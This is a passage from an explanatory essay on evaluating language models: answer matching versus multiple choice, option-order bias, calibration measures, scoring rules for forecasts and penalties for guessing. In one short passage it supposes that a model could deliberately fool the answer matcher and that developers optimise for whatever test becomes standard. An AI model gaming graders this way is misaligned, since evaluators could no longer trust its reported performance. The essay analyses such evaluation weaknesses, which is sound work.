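Answer matching removes the list. In the version that Chandak and colleagues tested, it works as follows:

1. The tester deletes the options and gives the model only the question.
2. The model reasons as it likes and marks its final answer.
3. A second model, the *matcher*, receives the question, the exam's right answer and the model's final answer.
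4. The matcher outputs 1 if the final answer includes everything in the right answer, in any wording, and 0 if it doesn't.

An answer passes if it is more specific than the key, such as "Labrador" for "dog", or if it is a number within 1% of the right one. The prompt tells the matcher to compare the response with the key and not to judge for itself whether the response is correct. If the key for the founding-year question is 1931, "It opened in 1931 and received its charter in 1936" passes and "the 1930s" fails. "1931 or 1936" might also pass, because the prompt allows a response to include "additional possible correct answers".

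To compare ways of grading, Chandak and colleagues used a statistic called *Scott's π*. Simple agreement between two graders can be misleading, because two graders who each mark 90% of answers right will agree most of the time even if they mark at random. Scott's π corrects for this:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_e = m² + (1 − m)²

Here P_o is the share of answers on which the graders agree, m is the average share of answers they mark right, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

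Suppose a model's free-form answers are right on 50 of 100 problems, its multiple-choice answers are right on 75, and the two results agree on 65. Then m is 0.625, P_e is about 0.53, and π is (0.65 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.25. The 65% agreement is not far above the roughly 53% expected by chance.

The table compares each method with the correctness of Qwen2.5-7B's free-form answers to the hardest problems in MATH. An answer counted as correct if a program found it mathematically equivalent to the reference answer.

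| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| The model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Tester compares the likelihoods of the options | 0.07 |

In about 85% of the disagreements for standard multiple choice, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the right answer. Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its π was only 0.43. The two methods often differed on which problems the model could solve.

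The comparison assumes that the goal is to find out whether a model can produce the answer. This is a reasonable standard, because people who read a leaderboard usually want to know how a model will answer their own questions, which rarely come with options. But multiple choice was always likely to do poorly by that standard, since it tests whether a model can choose an answer. Chandak and colleagues accept that it reliably measures performance on multiple-choice tests.

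MATH is also an easy case for a matcher, because most of the answers are short expressions. For MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, two of the researchers graded about 800 free-form responses per test by hand. The better matchers agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. But the graders also relied on the test's answer key. Their agreement with the matchers shows that the matchers can tell whether a response matches the key, but both will make the same mistake if the key is wrong.

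### How scores and rankings change

In July 2025, removing the answer options from GPQA Diamond lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points across models, and the best model scored 60% without them. Later models have very likely passed that score. The drop still matters because models may have room to improve on the free-form version of a test even when their multiple-choice scores are close to the maximum.

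The rankings also changed. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, perhaps because their developers had optimised them for conversation. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond. A buyer who picked a model by its multiple-choice rank could therefore have picked the wrong one for ordinary questions.

These results cover only part of each exam, because many questions, such as "Which of the following is correct?", make no sense without their options. Others are too vague without them or have several right answers. For MMLU-Pro, Chandak and colleagues used a model to filter about 12,000 questions down to 5,500, sampled 800 of those, and kept the 493 that both human graders considered specific enough and limited to one right answer. For GPQA Diamond, they kept 126 of 198 questions. The filtering removed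 a large share of the questions in law, psychology and history, so the free-form version of MMLU-Pro is weighted more toward science than the original. Filtering doesn't explain the drop on GPQA Diamond, because they compared both formats on the same 126 questions.

Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, and with a cheap matcher it cost less. When models see options, they tend to solve the problem first, and if their answer isn't listed, they try again or go through the options one by one. Generating this extra text costs more than running the matcher. In the entropy question, Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 J/K, didn't find it on the list, and picked 3.2 J/K as the closest option. A tester who saw only the letter would not know that the model had reached a different answer. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues) describes the general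 pattern, in which a model picks the option that seems least wrong.

The comparison of compute applies to models that write out their reasoning. When a tester only compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options, the model writes nothing, and multiple choice takes much less compute. It therefore appeals to developers who need to test a model many times during training.

### The case for keeping multiple choice

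The best argument for multiple choice is that nobody has to trust a grader. Each answer is a letter checked against a key, so a model can't win credit with vague wording or by listing several answers. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could deliberately fool the matcher. They expect developers to optimise for whatever test becomes standard, so they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well. A model that did well only with a matcher would then raise suspicion. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber add that having people or models rate replies to typical user requests is hard to extend to every subject and hard to reproduce.

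When a model writes more than a letter, automatic grading can misidentify the option it chose. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic ways of finding the chosen option with the judgement of human readers, using eight models with at most 8 billion parameters. When the prompt demanded a fixed format, a simple text search agreed with the readers at 0.98 on a scale like that of Scott's π. When the prompt asked the model to reason first, agreement fell to 0.84. Models often answer better when they can reason, so a tester may have to choose between a better answer and one that is easier to find.

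Choosing from listed options also suits some real tasks, such as comparing two replies or ranking search results, but these are a small part of what people ask models to do. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber estimate that only about 7% of requests in a 2023 collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something, while 71% of the tests in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 were multiple choice. They would keep the format for reading comprehension and for checking objective facts, and fix its flaws with methods that examiners developed for human students.

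One of these methods is a checklist for writing questions, which covers things like unclear wording and wrong options that nobody would pick. Another is *item response theory*, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Plain accuracy treats a question that only the best model gets right the same as one that only the worst gets right. Item response theory would give the latter a low or negative a, which often means that the question or its key is faulty. Examiners can also subtract points for wrong answers or ask for a confidence in each option.

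Another proposal is to have the model pick an option and explain its choice. *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks* tested 21 models on a strict version, in which they had to choose the right option and justify their verdict on every option. Scores fell by 10 to 45 percentage points. Some drop was inevitable because the new standard adds a requirement to the old one, but a drop of 45 points suggests that many correct choices had poor reasoning behind them. This format also loses some of the ease of grading multiple-choice questions, because someone has to grade the explanations.

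The *BenchMarker* audit of 12 benchmarks and 10 models supports the emphasis on better questions. Balepur and colleagues found that the ranking of the models didn't change when they removed questions with shortcuts, but when they removed badly written questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first, and some models moved by two places. The exact numbers are uncertain because language models flagged the questions and agreed only moderately with human annotators.

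The audit also shows that revising a benchmark can introduce new flaws. MMLU-Pro added wrong options to MMLU's questions to make them harder, but the share of questions flagged for having more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one example, the right answer to a question about the change in an element's atomic number is "zero", and "does not change" is marked wrong. Both are correct, so a model can solve the problem and still have to guess which wording will be scored as right.

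### The effect of order and wording

Even on a well-written question, reordering the options can change the result. In Ovcharov's study, Llama 3.1 8B chose A for 92% of the questions when given only the options. It scored 29.2%, slightly above chance, only because A was the correct answer more often than the other letters. Ovcharov corrected for this by putting the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. A model that ignores the content of the options then averages 25%, so any score above that comes from their content. After the correction, GPT-5.6 was 26.5 points above chance, while 14 of the 18 models were within about 3 points of it.

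Patterns in the format can have an even larger effect. *ABCD* (2026) describes a test called NonsenseQA, in which the questions and options are random words and the "right" option is chosen at random. Several of 13 open models scored above 95% by picking up patterns in the test's layout.

Wording matters most when a tester scores options by their likelihood. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, so both had access to the same facts. On ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, the smallest English model scored 71.6% and its Spanish counterpart 66.3%, each in its own language. When the models had to write the answer themselves, they scored almost the same, 33.1% and 33.2%. The likelihood test had apparently measured how familiar each model was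 with the phrasing of the answers.

They also replaced each right answer with whichever paraphrase the model found most probable, leaving the wrong options unchanged. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for the smallest model and 14 for the larger ones. They take this as evidence that the models knew the answers to many of the questions they had missed. It is weaker evidence than the English-Spanish comparison, because using an option's most probable paraphrase makes the model more likely to choose that option whether or not it knows the option is right. Replacing only the wrong options in the same way lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points.

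Janeiro and colleagues propose ParaEval, which is fairer because it scores each option by the best of up to six wordings. This cut the gap between the matched models to under one point. They also cite Brittlebench, a 2026 study in which rewording prompts without changing their meaning lowered the scores of leading models by up to 12% and reversed the models' ranking in most comparisons.

### Training on one format or several

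If multiple-choice accuracy measured only knowledge, training that raised it should also help a model answer the same questions in other formats. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, using 11,842 questions, each rewritten as multiple choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended. A model solved a question in a given format if it correctly answered at least two of three paraphrases.

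GLM4-9B, a small open model, solved 77% of the questions in at least one format but only 12% in all four. Guessing inflates the larger figure, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. A model that guessed at random each time would get at least two of three true-or-false paraphrases right half the time, and at least two of three four-option paraphrases right about 16% of the time. Guessing alone would therefore solve about 58% of the questions in at least one format.

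The training results are more informative. The table compares the original model, a model trained only on multiple-choice questions, and a model trained on the same number of examples but with 30% of the questions expanded into all four formats.

| GLM4-9B | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Solved in all four formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Trained on multiple choice only | 53.2% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
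| Trained on several formats | 51.1% | 30.7% | 17.8% |

Training on multiple choice added more than five points to the multiple-choice score and nothing to the open-ended one. A developer who chose between these two trained models by multiple-choice score alone would pick the one that is worse at answering questions without a list of options.

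## Calibration with and without listed answers

If the tester in the founding-year example promises that one of the four listed years is right, a coherent model divides its credence in each year by the total for all four, 0.60. Its credence in 1931 rises from 0.30 to 0.50, although all it has learned about the institution is that the founding year is on the list.

The confidence a model reports on a multiple-choice exam is therefore its credence conditional on the correct answer being listed. The tester guarantees this condition and never asks how likely the model thought it was. Suppose another model has credences of 0.50 in 1931, 0.25 in 1936, 0.17 in 1929 and 0.08 in 1941, and rules out all other years. Both models report 0.50 for 1931 when given the list, but without it the first reports 0.30 and the second still reports 0.50. If answers like this are right 30% of the time, the second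 model is badly overconfident, but an exam that lists these four years can't reveal it.

A coherent model's confidence also depends on the wrong options. If the tester had listed 1931 alongside three years from the 1600s, such a model would be certain of 1931 if it was sure of the century. Dividing by 0.60 is correct only if the tester was equally likely to offer this list whichever of the four years was right. A tester who tends to put the right year between two wrong ones gives the model another clue, which should change its confidence.

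### The same questions in both formats

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested nine models on the same questions with and without answer options. The hardest set was SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions. Without options, each model wrote an answer and stated its confidence. With options, it chose between the right answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o mini, and the prompt stated that the right answer was among them. The idea of listing options came from a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident if they consider alternatives before deciding.

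GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73% and its ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037 when answer options were listed. The table shows results for four of the models, without options before each arrow and with options after it. The last column is calculated from the study's figures, not reported in the study. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE.

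| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% → 73.4% | 0.450 → 0.037 | 80% → 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% → 65.4% | 0.612 → 0.165 | 82% → 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.7% → 55.8% | 0.760 → 0.239 | 89% → 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% → 47.4% | 0.750 → 0.320 | 83% → 79% |

Without options, the models' true average confidence is probably close to these ceilings, because models that are wrong this often have little room to be underconfident. The ceilings could be a few points too low if Chhikara left unanswered questions out of the ECE. With options, GPT-4o's average confidence must have been between 70% and 77%, so it probably fell by 3 to 10 points while accuracy rose by 38. Most of the improvement in ECE came from accuracy rising toward a confidence that was already high. The small drop in confidence may be the effect Chhikara hoped for, but it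 explains much less of the improvement.

A coherent model's confidence should have gone up, because dividing a credence by a probability below 1 makes it larger. But these models' stated confidence without options was already suited to a question with the answer listed. One explanation is that they treated the answers they had come up with as certain to include the correct one, the mistake van Fraassen's bad-lot argument warns against. A simpler explanation is that they tended to give a confidence near 80% on any hard question.

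A model can get a low ECE by stating the same confidence every time, so these figures also can't show how well GPT-4o's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. *AUROC* is a more suitable measure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and a score of 50% is no better than chance.

A model can have this kind of self-knowledge without being well calibrated. Plaut et al. (2025), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, found that chatbots' probabilities on multiple-choice questions help predict which answers are right even though they are badly calibrated. They expect that, under current training methods, the predictions will improve as models become more capable but the calibration will not. Longer lists of options may make the predictions worse. *Self-Ensemble*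 reports that when a question has many options, models are underconfident in their right answers and overconfident in their wrong ones.

On TriviaQA, a much easier set of questions, adding options raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 90% to 96% but also raised its ECE slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated the model's confidence, but overconfidence can explain only part of the 0.083. A model that is right 95.55% of the time can be overconfident by at most 4.45 points on average, even if its confidence is always 100%. Overconfidence therefore contributes at most 0.0445, and the remaining 0.038 or more must come from groups of answers where GPT-4o was underconfident.

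### How confidence responds to difficulty

The models in Chhikara's study are now old. The closest newer evidence is *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. These models are no longer the strongest either, and the study isn't a replication because it didn't ask the same questions with and without options.

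The average obscures the *hard-easy effect*, a pattern psychologists have long observed in people. Overconfidence grows as questions get harder, and easy questions produce underconfidence. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and most were underconfident on science questions and school reading tests. All three sets were multiple choice, so listing the options does not by itself prevent overconfidence.

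The usual explanation is statistical. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only as far as the model detects it. Confidence therefore varies less than accuracy, which produces overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. This fits Chhikara's results well. Listing answer options makes a question easier, so accuracy rises a great deal while confidence hardly changes, and a very overconfident model looks much better calibrated. On questions that were already easy, the same change can make the model underconfident.

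Michael and colleagues wrote a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. They give a model a person's sex and minimum age, and the model guesses the age at which the person will die. It also gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. No answers are listed, and the researchers can calculate the true probability from American life tables. With the 1-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%.

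Models trained to reason at length did much better on this test, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the ordinary chat models. For each 10-point increase in question difficulty, overconfidence grew by about 7 points in the chat models and by less than 2 in the reasoning models. It grew by almost 10 points in Claude Haiku 3, which means that model's confidence barely changed with difficulty.

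This suggests that a reasoning model would lose less calibration than GPT-4o did when a tester removes the options. But LifeEval questions state how wide the margin is, which makes their difficulty easy to judge. A question about an obscure award gives no such indication, so a model that produces the wrong name may still treat the question as easy.

### Confidence from repeated answers

Stated confidence depends on how a model has learned to talk about itself. Token probabilities avoid that problem but are awkward without a list, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are separate texts with separate probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, combine such texts by sampling:

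1. The tester draws 50 answers to the same question at temperature 1.
2. Another model, or a simple program for maths questions, groups the answers that mean the same thing.
3. The largest group supplies the model's answer, and its share of the 50 is the model's confidence.

If 15 of a model's 50 answers to the founding-year question give 1931, in any wording, and no other year appears as often, 1931 counts as the model's answer, with a confidence of 0.30. The other 35 answers stay in the total, so this confidence isn't conditional on a list of possible answers. A model is calibrated in this sense if its most common answers are right as often as their shares predict, so that those with a confidence of 0.30 are right 30% of the time.

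Nobody trains a model directly for this, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining can produce it anyway. Suppose a model's largest group has a 70% share on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. If the model moved probability away from its favoured answers until their share was 60%, its average penalty per question would change by

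−0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) − 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ −0.023

So the miscalibrated model has missed an improvement. A similar argument explained why pretraining tends to keep δ small in Kalai and colleagues' theorem. Here the full argument has three steps, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove only one of them outright:

- *Calibration means that no such improvement is left.* They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty.
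- *Pretraining finds the improvements that are easy to learn.* This is an assumption. It is plausible, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible, but the existing proofs cover only weaker claims.
- *The adjustment is easy if the model can predict its own answers.* To shift probability toward or away from "Paris", in any wording, the model has to know from the first token how likely it is to end up saying Paris. They prove that a small addition to such a model could make the adjustment, though not that training would discover it.

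The model doesn't need to know the right answer for any of this. It only needs to know what it is likely to say.

The theory predicts good calibration for base models that answer immediately, but gives no reason to expect it after reinforcement learning or when a model reasons step by step. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on two sets of maths problems and two of trivia, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. Many of the models with further training were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

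Some methods of further training harm calibration more than others. The researchers compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate good replies were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, which was also trained on pairs of better and worse replies, was much less well calibrated. This fits the theory, because imitation uses the same penalty as pretraining, while training on pairs rewards the preferred reply without rewarding accurate probabilities.

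Step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration on the maths problems and made base models underconfident. When a model works through a problem 50 times, arithmetic errors may scatter 20 of the answers while the other 30 agree. Its confidence is then 0.60, although the most common answer to such problems is almost always right. The third step of the argument fails because the model can't predict how its final answers will be distributed before it starts reasoning. To test this explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict a model's spread of final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

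These results are encouraging for the Belief view, but they apply mostly to models that few people use. A model can also be calibrated in this way while knowing very little. For example, a base model can be calibrated on SimpleQA by giving many different answers to most questions and being wrong about nearly all of them.

### Questions with several right answers

The share of answers in the largest group makes sense as a measure of confidence only if the question has one right answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares two questions about headache pills. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model says acetaminophen 18 times out of 20, so its confidence is 0.90. Asked to name any headache drug sold without a prescription, it says acetaminophen 6 times, ibuprofen 12 times and something wrong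 twice. It is still right 18 times out of 20, but its confidence is now 0.30 in acetaminophen and 0.60 in ibuprofen.

An answer's share estimates how likely a text is to give that answer, but the user wants to know how likely the answer is to be right. The two are the same when only one answer is right.

Wang and colleagues built a test of 12,000 questions, each with one, two, four or six right answers. For example, a question might be to name one person who won a certain award between two dates. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B.

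| | One right answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Confidence from agreement between samples | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

When a question has more right answers, the model is correct more often, but its repeated answers agree less. Confidence measured by this agreement is 3 points too high on questions with one right answer and 26 points too low on questions with six. The confidence the model states is far too high however many right answers there are. Agreement fell nearly three times as much for the 70-billion-parameter Llama as for the 8-billion one, probably because the larger model can produce more of the right answers and alternates between them. A tester who relied on agreement would therefore penalise the larger model for being able to give more right answers.

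Their remedy adds up the probabilities that the model gave to all its sampled answers. The sum is high when the samples are concentrated on a few likely answers, even if those answers differ from each other, and low when they are spread over many unlikely ones. On questions with a mixture of one, two, four and six right answers, the method had an AUROC of 76.7%, against 75.3% for the best of the 15 existing methods. On questions with a single right answer, it did about as well as the best of them.

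The gain is small, and a higher AUROC doesn't show that the scores are calibrated. The founding-year example gives a reason to doubt that they are. A set of samples containing 1931, 1936, 1929 and 1941 has a total of at least 0.60, although at most one of these years is right and the most likely one has a credence of 0.30. For a question like this, the sum estimates the probability that the right answer is among the candidates, not the probability that the model's answer is right. The first probability is useful to know, and a multiple-choice exam leaves it out.

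### Confidence in a model's own answers

Further training also worsened calibration when the answer options were listed. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their chatbot versions on MMLU, using the probabilities of the option letters. Training the models to follow instructions raised average accuracy by 3.7 points, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131. Using the standard chat format, with separate user and assistant turns, added another 0.027 to ECE.

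One study tested the hypothesis that chatbots are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. The researchers showed each model a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. They measured confidence as the probability of the word "true", as a percentage, and as a phrase such as "somewhat high". Depending on the measure, the models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own.

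This runs against *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, which should have made the models trust the user's answers more. GPT-5.2 showed a gap of 8 to 22 points on MMLU, so the effect isn't confined to small models. It also doesn't depend on multiple choice, since the average gap was still 8 to 20 points when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues removed the options from MMLU and repeated the experiment on the six open models.

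In the multiple-choice version, the model's "own" answer is just the one placed in the assistant's turn. The researchers put all four options there, one at a time, so the model was usually judging an answer it would not have picked. The bias seems to come from the answer's position in the conversation, whether or not the model produced it.

A coherent model's confidences in the four options would add up to 100%. The average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend moving a model's answer into the user's turn before asking how sure it is. This requires no retraining and cut ECE on MMLU by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, though the totals show that the models were still very overconfident.

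Some of that improvement was almost guaranteed. Three of the four options are wrong, so the right average confidence is 25%, and anything that makes an overconfident model less confident will bring its average closer to 25%. The researchers generally saw no clear difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. The change of turn seems to lower a model's confidence more than it helps the model recognise its mistakes.

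### Scoring free-form forecasts

A tester who wants honest confidence without a list of answers must score the answer and its probability together. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), including some of the researchers who developed answer matching, did this for predictions about the news in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. One question, for example, is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model names one person and states a probability q that the name is right. After the event, a second model checks the name against the outcome.

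They don't list possible outcomes, because they think much of the skill in forecasting is thinking of a possibility that others have missed. Lists also make it easier to be right by luck. On a yes-or-no question, a model with poor reasoning still has an even chance of being right, so a training method that rewards right answers will often reward bad reasoning.

The score is

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right
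- −q² if the answer is wrong

A q of 0 scores 0 either way. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q²

The expected score is highest when q = p, where it equals p². A model therefore does best by its own credences if it names the answer it finds most likely and reports its credence honestly. In the founding-year example, answering 1931 with a q of 0.30 has an expected score of 0.09, while answering 1936 with an honest 0.15 has one of 0.0225. If the model reports 0.50 for 1931, as it would if the four years were listed, its expected score falls to 0.05. If it reports 0.90, its expected score is −0.27.

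The formula combines the two views in one number, since the model has to pick the best available answer and have the right level of confidence in it. A model could easily raise p by answering vaguely, so the questions specify the form of the answer, such as a person's full name. The score doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among other answers, so a model that gives its remaining 0.70 to one other year scores the same as one that spreads it over fifty.

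Chandak and colleagues used the score to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions that other models wrote from news articles. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, stresses that the training depended heavily on careful filtering. Many of the unfiltered questions gave away their answers, and training on them made the model worse.

Rewarding accuracy alone harmed calibration, because a model then gains nothing by reporting an honest probability. Using only the score above gave the model almost no incentive to look for a better guess on hard questions. If its best guess has a 5% chance of being right, its expected score is at most 0.0025, and it can simply report a q near 0 instead of searching further. The researchers therefore combined the two rewards. The added point for a right answer doesn't depend on q, so it leaves the best q unchanged while rewarding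 the model for finding the right answer.

On questions about events between May and August 2025, the trained model matched much larger commercial models of the time in both accuracy and calibration. Its calibration also improved on unrelated tests. Its training used reinforcement learning, which Nakkiran and colleagues found often damages calibration. The two results don't conflict directly, because the first concerns stated probabilities and the second concerns agreement between samples. Together they suggest that the damage depends on what the training rewards, and that developers can teach a model to state better-calibrated confidence in answers it wasn't given in a list.

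## Abstention and the scoring of wrong answers

So far, the model in the founding-year example has had to name a year. Suppose it can also reply "I don't know". On most tests this reply scores 0 points, the same as a wrong answer, and a right answer scores 1. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is better unless p is 0. With four listed options, even a model that knows nothing scores 0.25 on average by picking at random. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds this incentive to guess in four of the best-known benchmarks, none of which gives credit for abstaining: MMLU, HellaSwag, the programming test HumanEval and the school-maths test GSM8K.

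On the Choice view, a model taking such a test should therefore never abstain. Its answers then can't show whether it has suspended judgement, which is an attitude to a question rather than a reply to it.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

which is above 0 only if p is greater than

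t = L / (1 + L)

The *correctness threshold* is 0.50 when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, 0.75 when it is 3, and 0.90 when it is 9. A tester who wants a particular threshold t can set the penalty to L = t / (1 − t).

In the founding-year example, suppose a wrong answer loses half a point, so the threshold for answering is 1/3. The table shows what the model should do in three formats. In the last format, the tester no longer promises that one of the four years is right.

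| Format | Probability that 1931 is right | Expected score for 1931 | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.70 = −0.05 | "I don't know", which scores 0 |
| Four years, one of them right | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.50 = +0.25 | 1931 |
| Four years and "none of these" | 0.30 | −0.05 | "None of these", which scores 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.60 = +0.10 |

For any penalty between about 0.43 and 1, the model is rational to abstain without answer options and to answer with them. A tester therefore can't use a multiple-choice exam to predict how often a model should abstain without options. In Chhikara's experiment, GPT-4o left 7.88% of questions unattempted without options and 0.02% with them. A rational model would also abstain less when given options.

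The last row also shows that "none of these" and "I don't know" are different replies. "None of these" is a claim about the institution, and it is wrong if the founding year is on the list.

### Penalties for guessing in human exams

Examiners faced the same problem with students. On a question with C options, they usually subtracted 1/(C − 1) points for a wrong answer, which makes a blind guess worth 0 on average. The American SAT used this rule until 2016, taking off a quarter of a point on questions with five options. But a student who could rule out one of the five options still gained about 0.06 points on average by guessing among the other four (0.25 − 0.75 × 0.25).

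Some exams discourage guessing more than others. India's entrance exam for medical schools, NEET, gives 4 marks for a right answer and takes off 1 for a wrong one. With four options, even a blind guess earns a quarter of a mark on average, so students should never leave a blank. The American Mathematics Competitions give 6 points for a right answer, 1.5 for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns R, a blank A and a wrong answer W, answering scores better on average only when the chance of being right is above (A − W) / (R − W), which is 0.25 here. A blind guess among the five options has only a 0.20 chance of being right, so leaving a blank is better.

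These rules also test a student's attitude to risk. Two students may both be 40% sure of an answer, and the more cautious one may leave a blank even though guessing would raise their expected score. The examiner sees one answer and one blank and may conclude that the students know different amounts.

In 1965 the statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed asking students for the probability of every option instead. The examiner then scores these probabilities with a rule that rewards honest reports, such as the squared-distance score from Joyce's proof, where lower is better. When the tester guarantees that one of the four founding years is right, the model's credences are 0.50, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.08. Reporting them honestly gives an expected score of about 0.65. Reporting 0.25 for every year, which amounts to "I don't know", gives 0.75, and reporting certainty in 1931 gives 1.00.

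De Finetti's method suits the Belief view because it collects credences directly, and the examiner can apply any threshold to them afterwards. But these credences are still conditional on the list of answers, like any confidence reported on a multiple-choice exam.

### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues blame chatbots' errors partly on tests that reward guessing. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, and under the grading instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply that contains made-up facts.

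They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Chhikara also used. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half. The last four columns, calculated from the published percentages, show each model's net score per 100 questions under different penalties for wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
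|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 | −651 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 | −212 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order. With a penalty of 1 or more, both models score lower than a program that always outputs "I don't know". The comparison is harsh, since nobody had told the models that they would lose points for wrong answers.

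Kalai and colleagues want each test question to state its scoring rule. The question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. They want this rule in the benchmarks developers already use to rank models, because they expect a few separate tests of honesty to have little effect against hundreds that reward guessing. When the penalty is unstated, the ranking depends on its size, with higher penalties favouring more cautious models. If the question states the penalty, a single model could adjust its behaviour and score best at every threshold.

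A tester can also ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains when it should. This tests calibration through the model's behaviour, without requiring it to state a probability.

*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, describes an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the program returned the first answer. Otherwise, it returned "I don't know". This reduced the number of wrong answers but also removed some right ones.

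When the prompt didn't state the scoring rule, the precaution lowered the models' net scores. When the prompt stated a rule that gave partial credit for abstaining, all four models abstained more often, and the precaution raised their scores. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the first result is inevitable, because replacing an answer with "I don't know" can lose points but never gain them. The increase in abstention is more informative because it shows that these models adjusted their answers to the rule to some extent.

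### Objections to stated penalties

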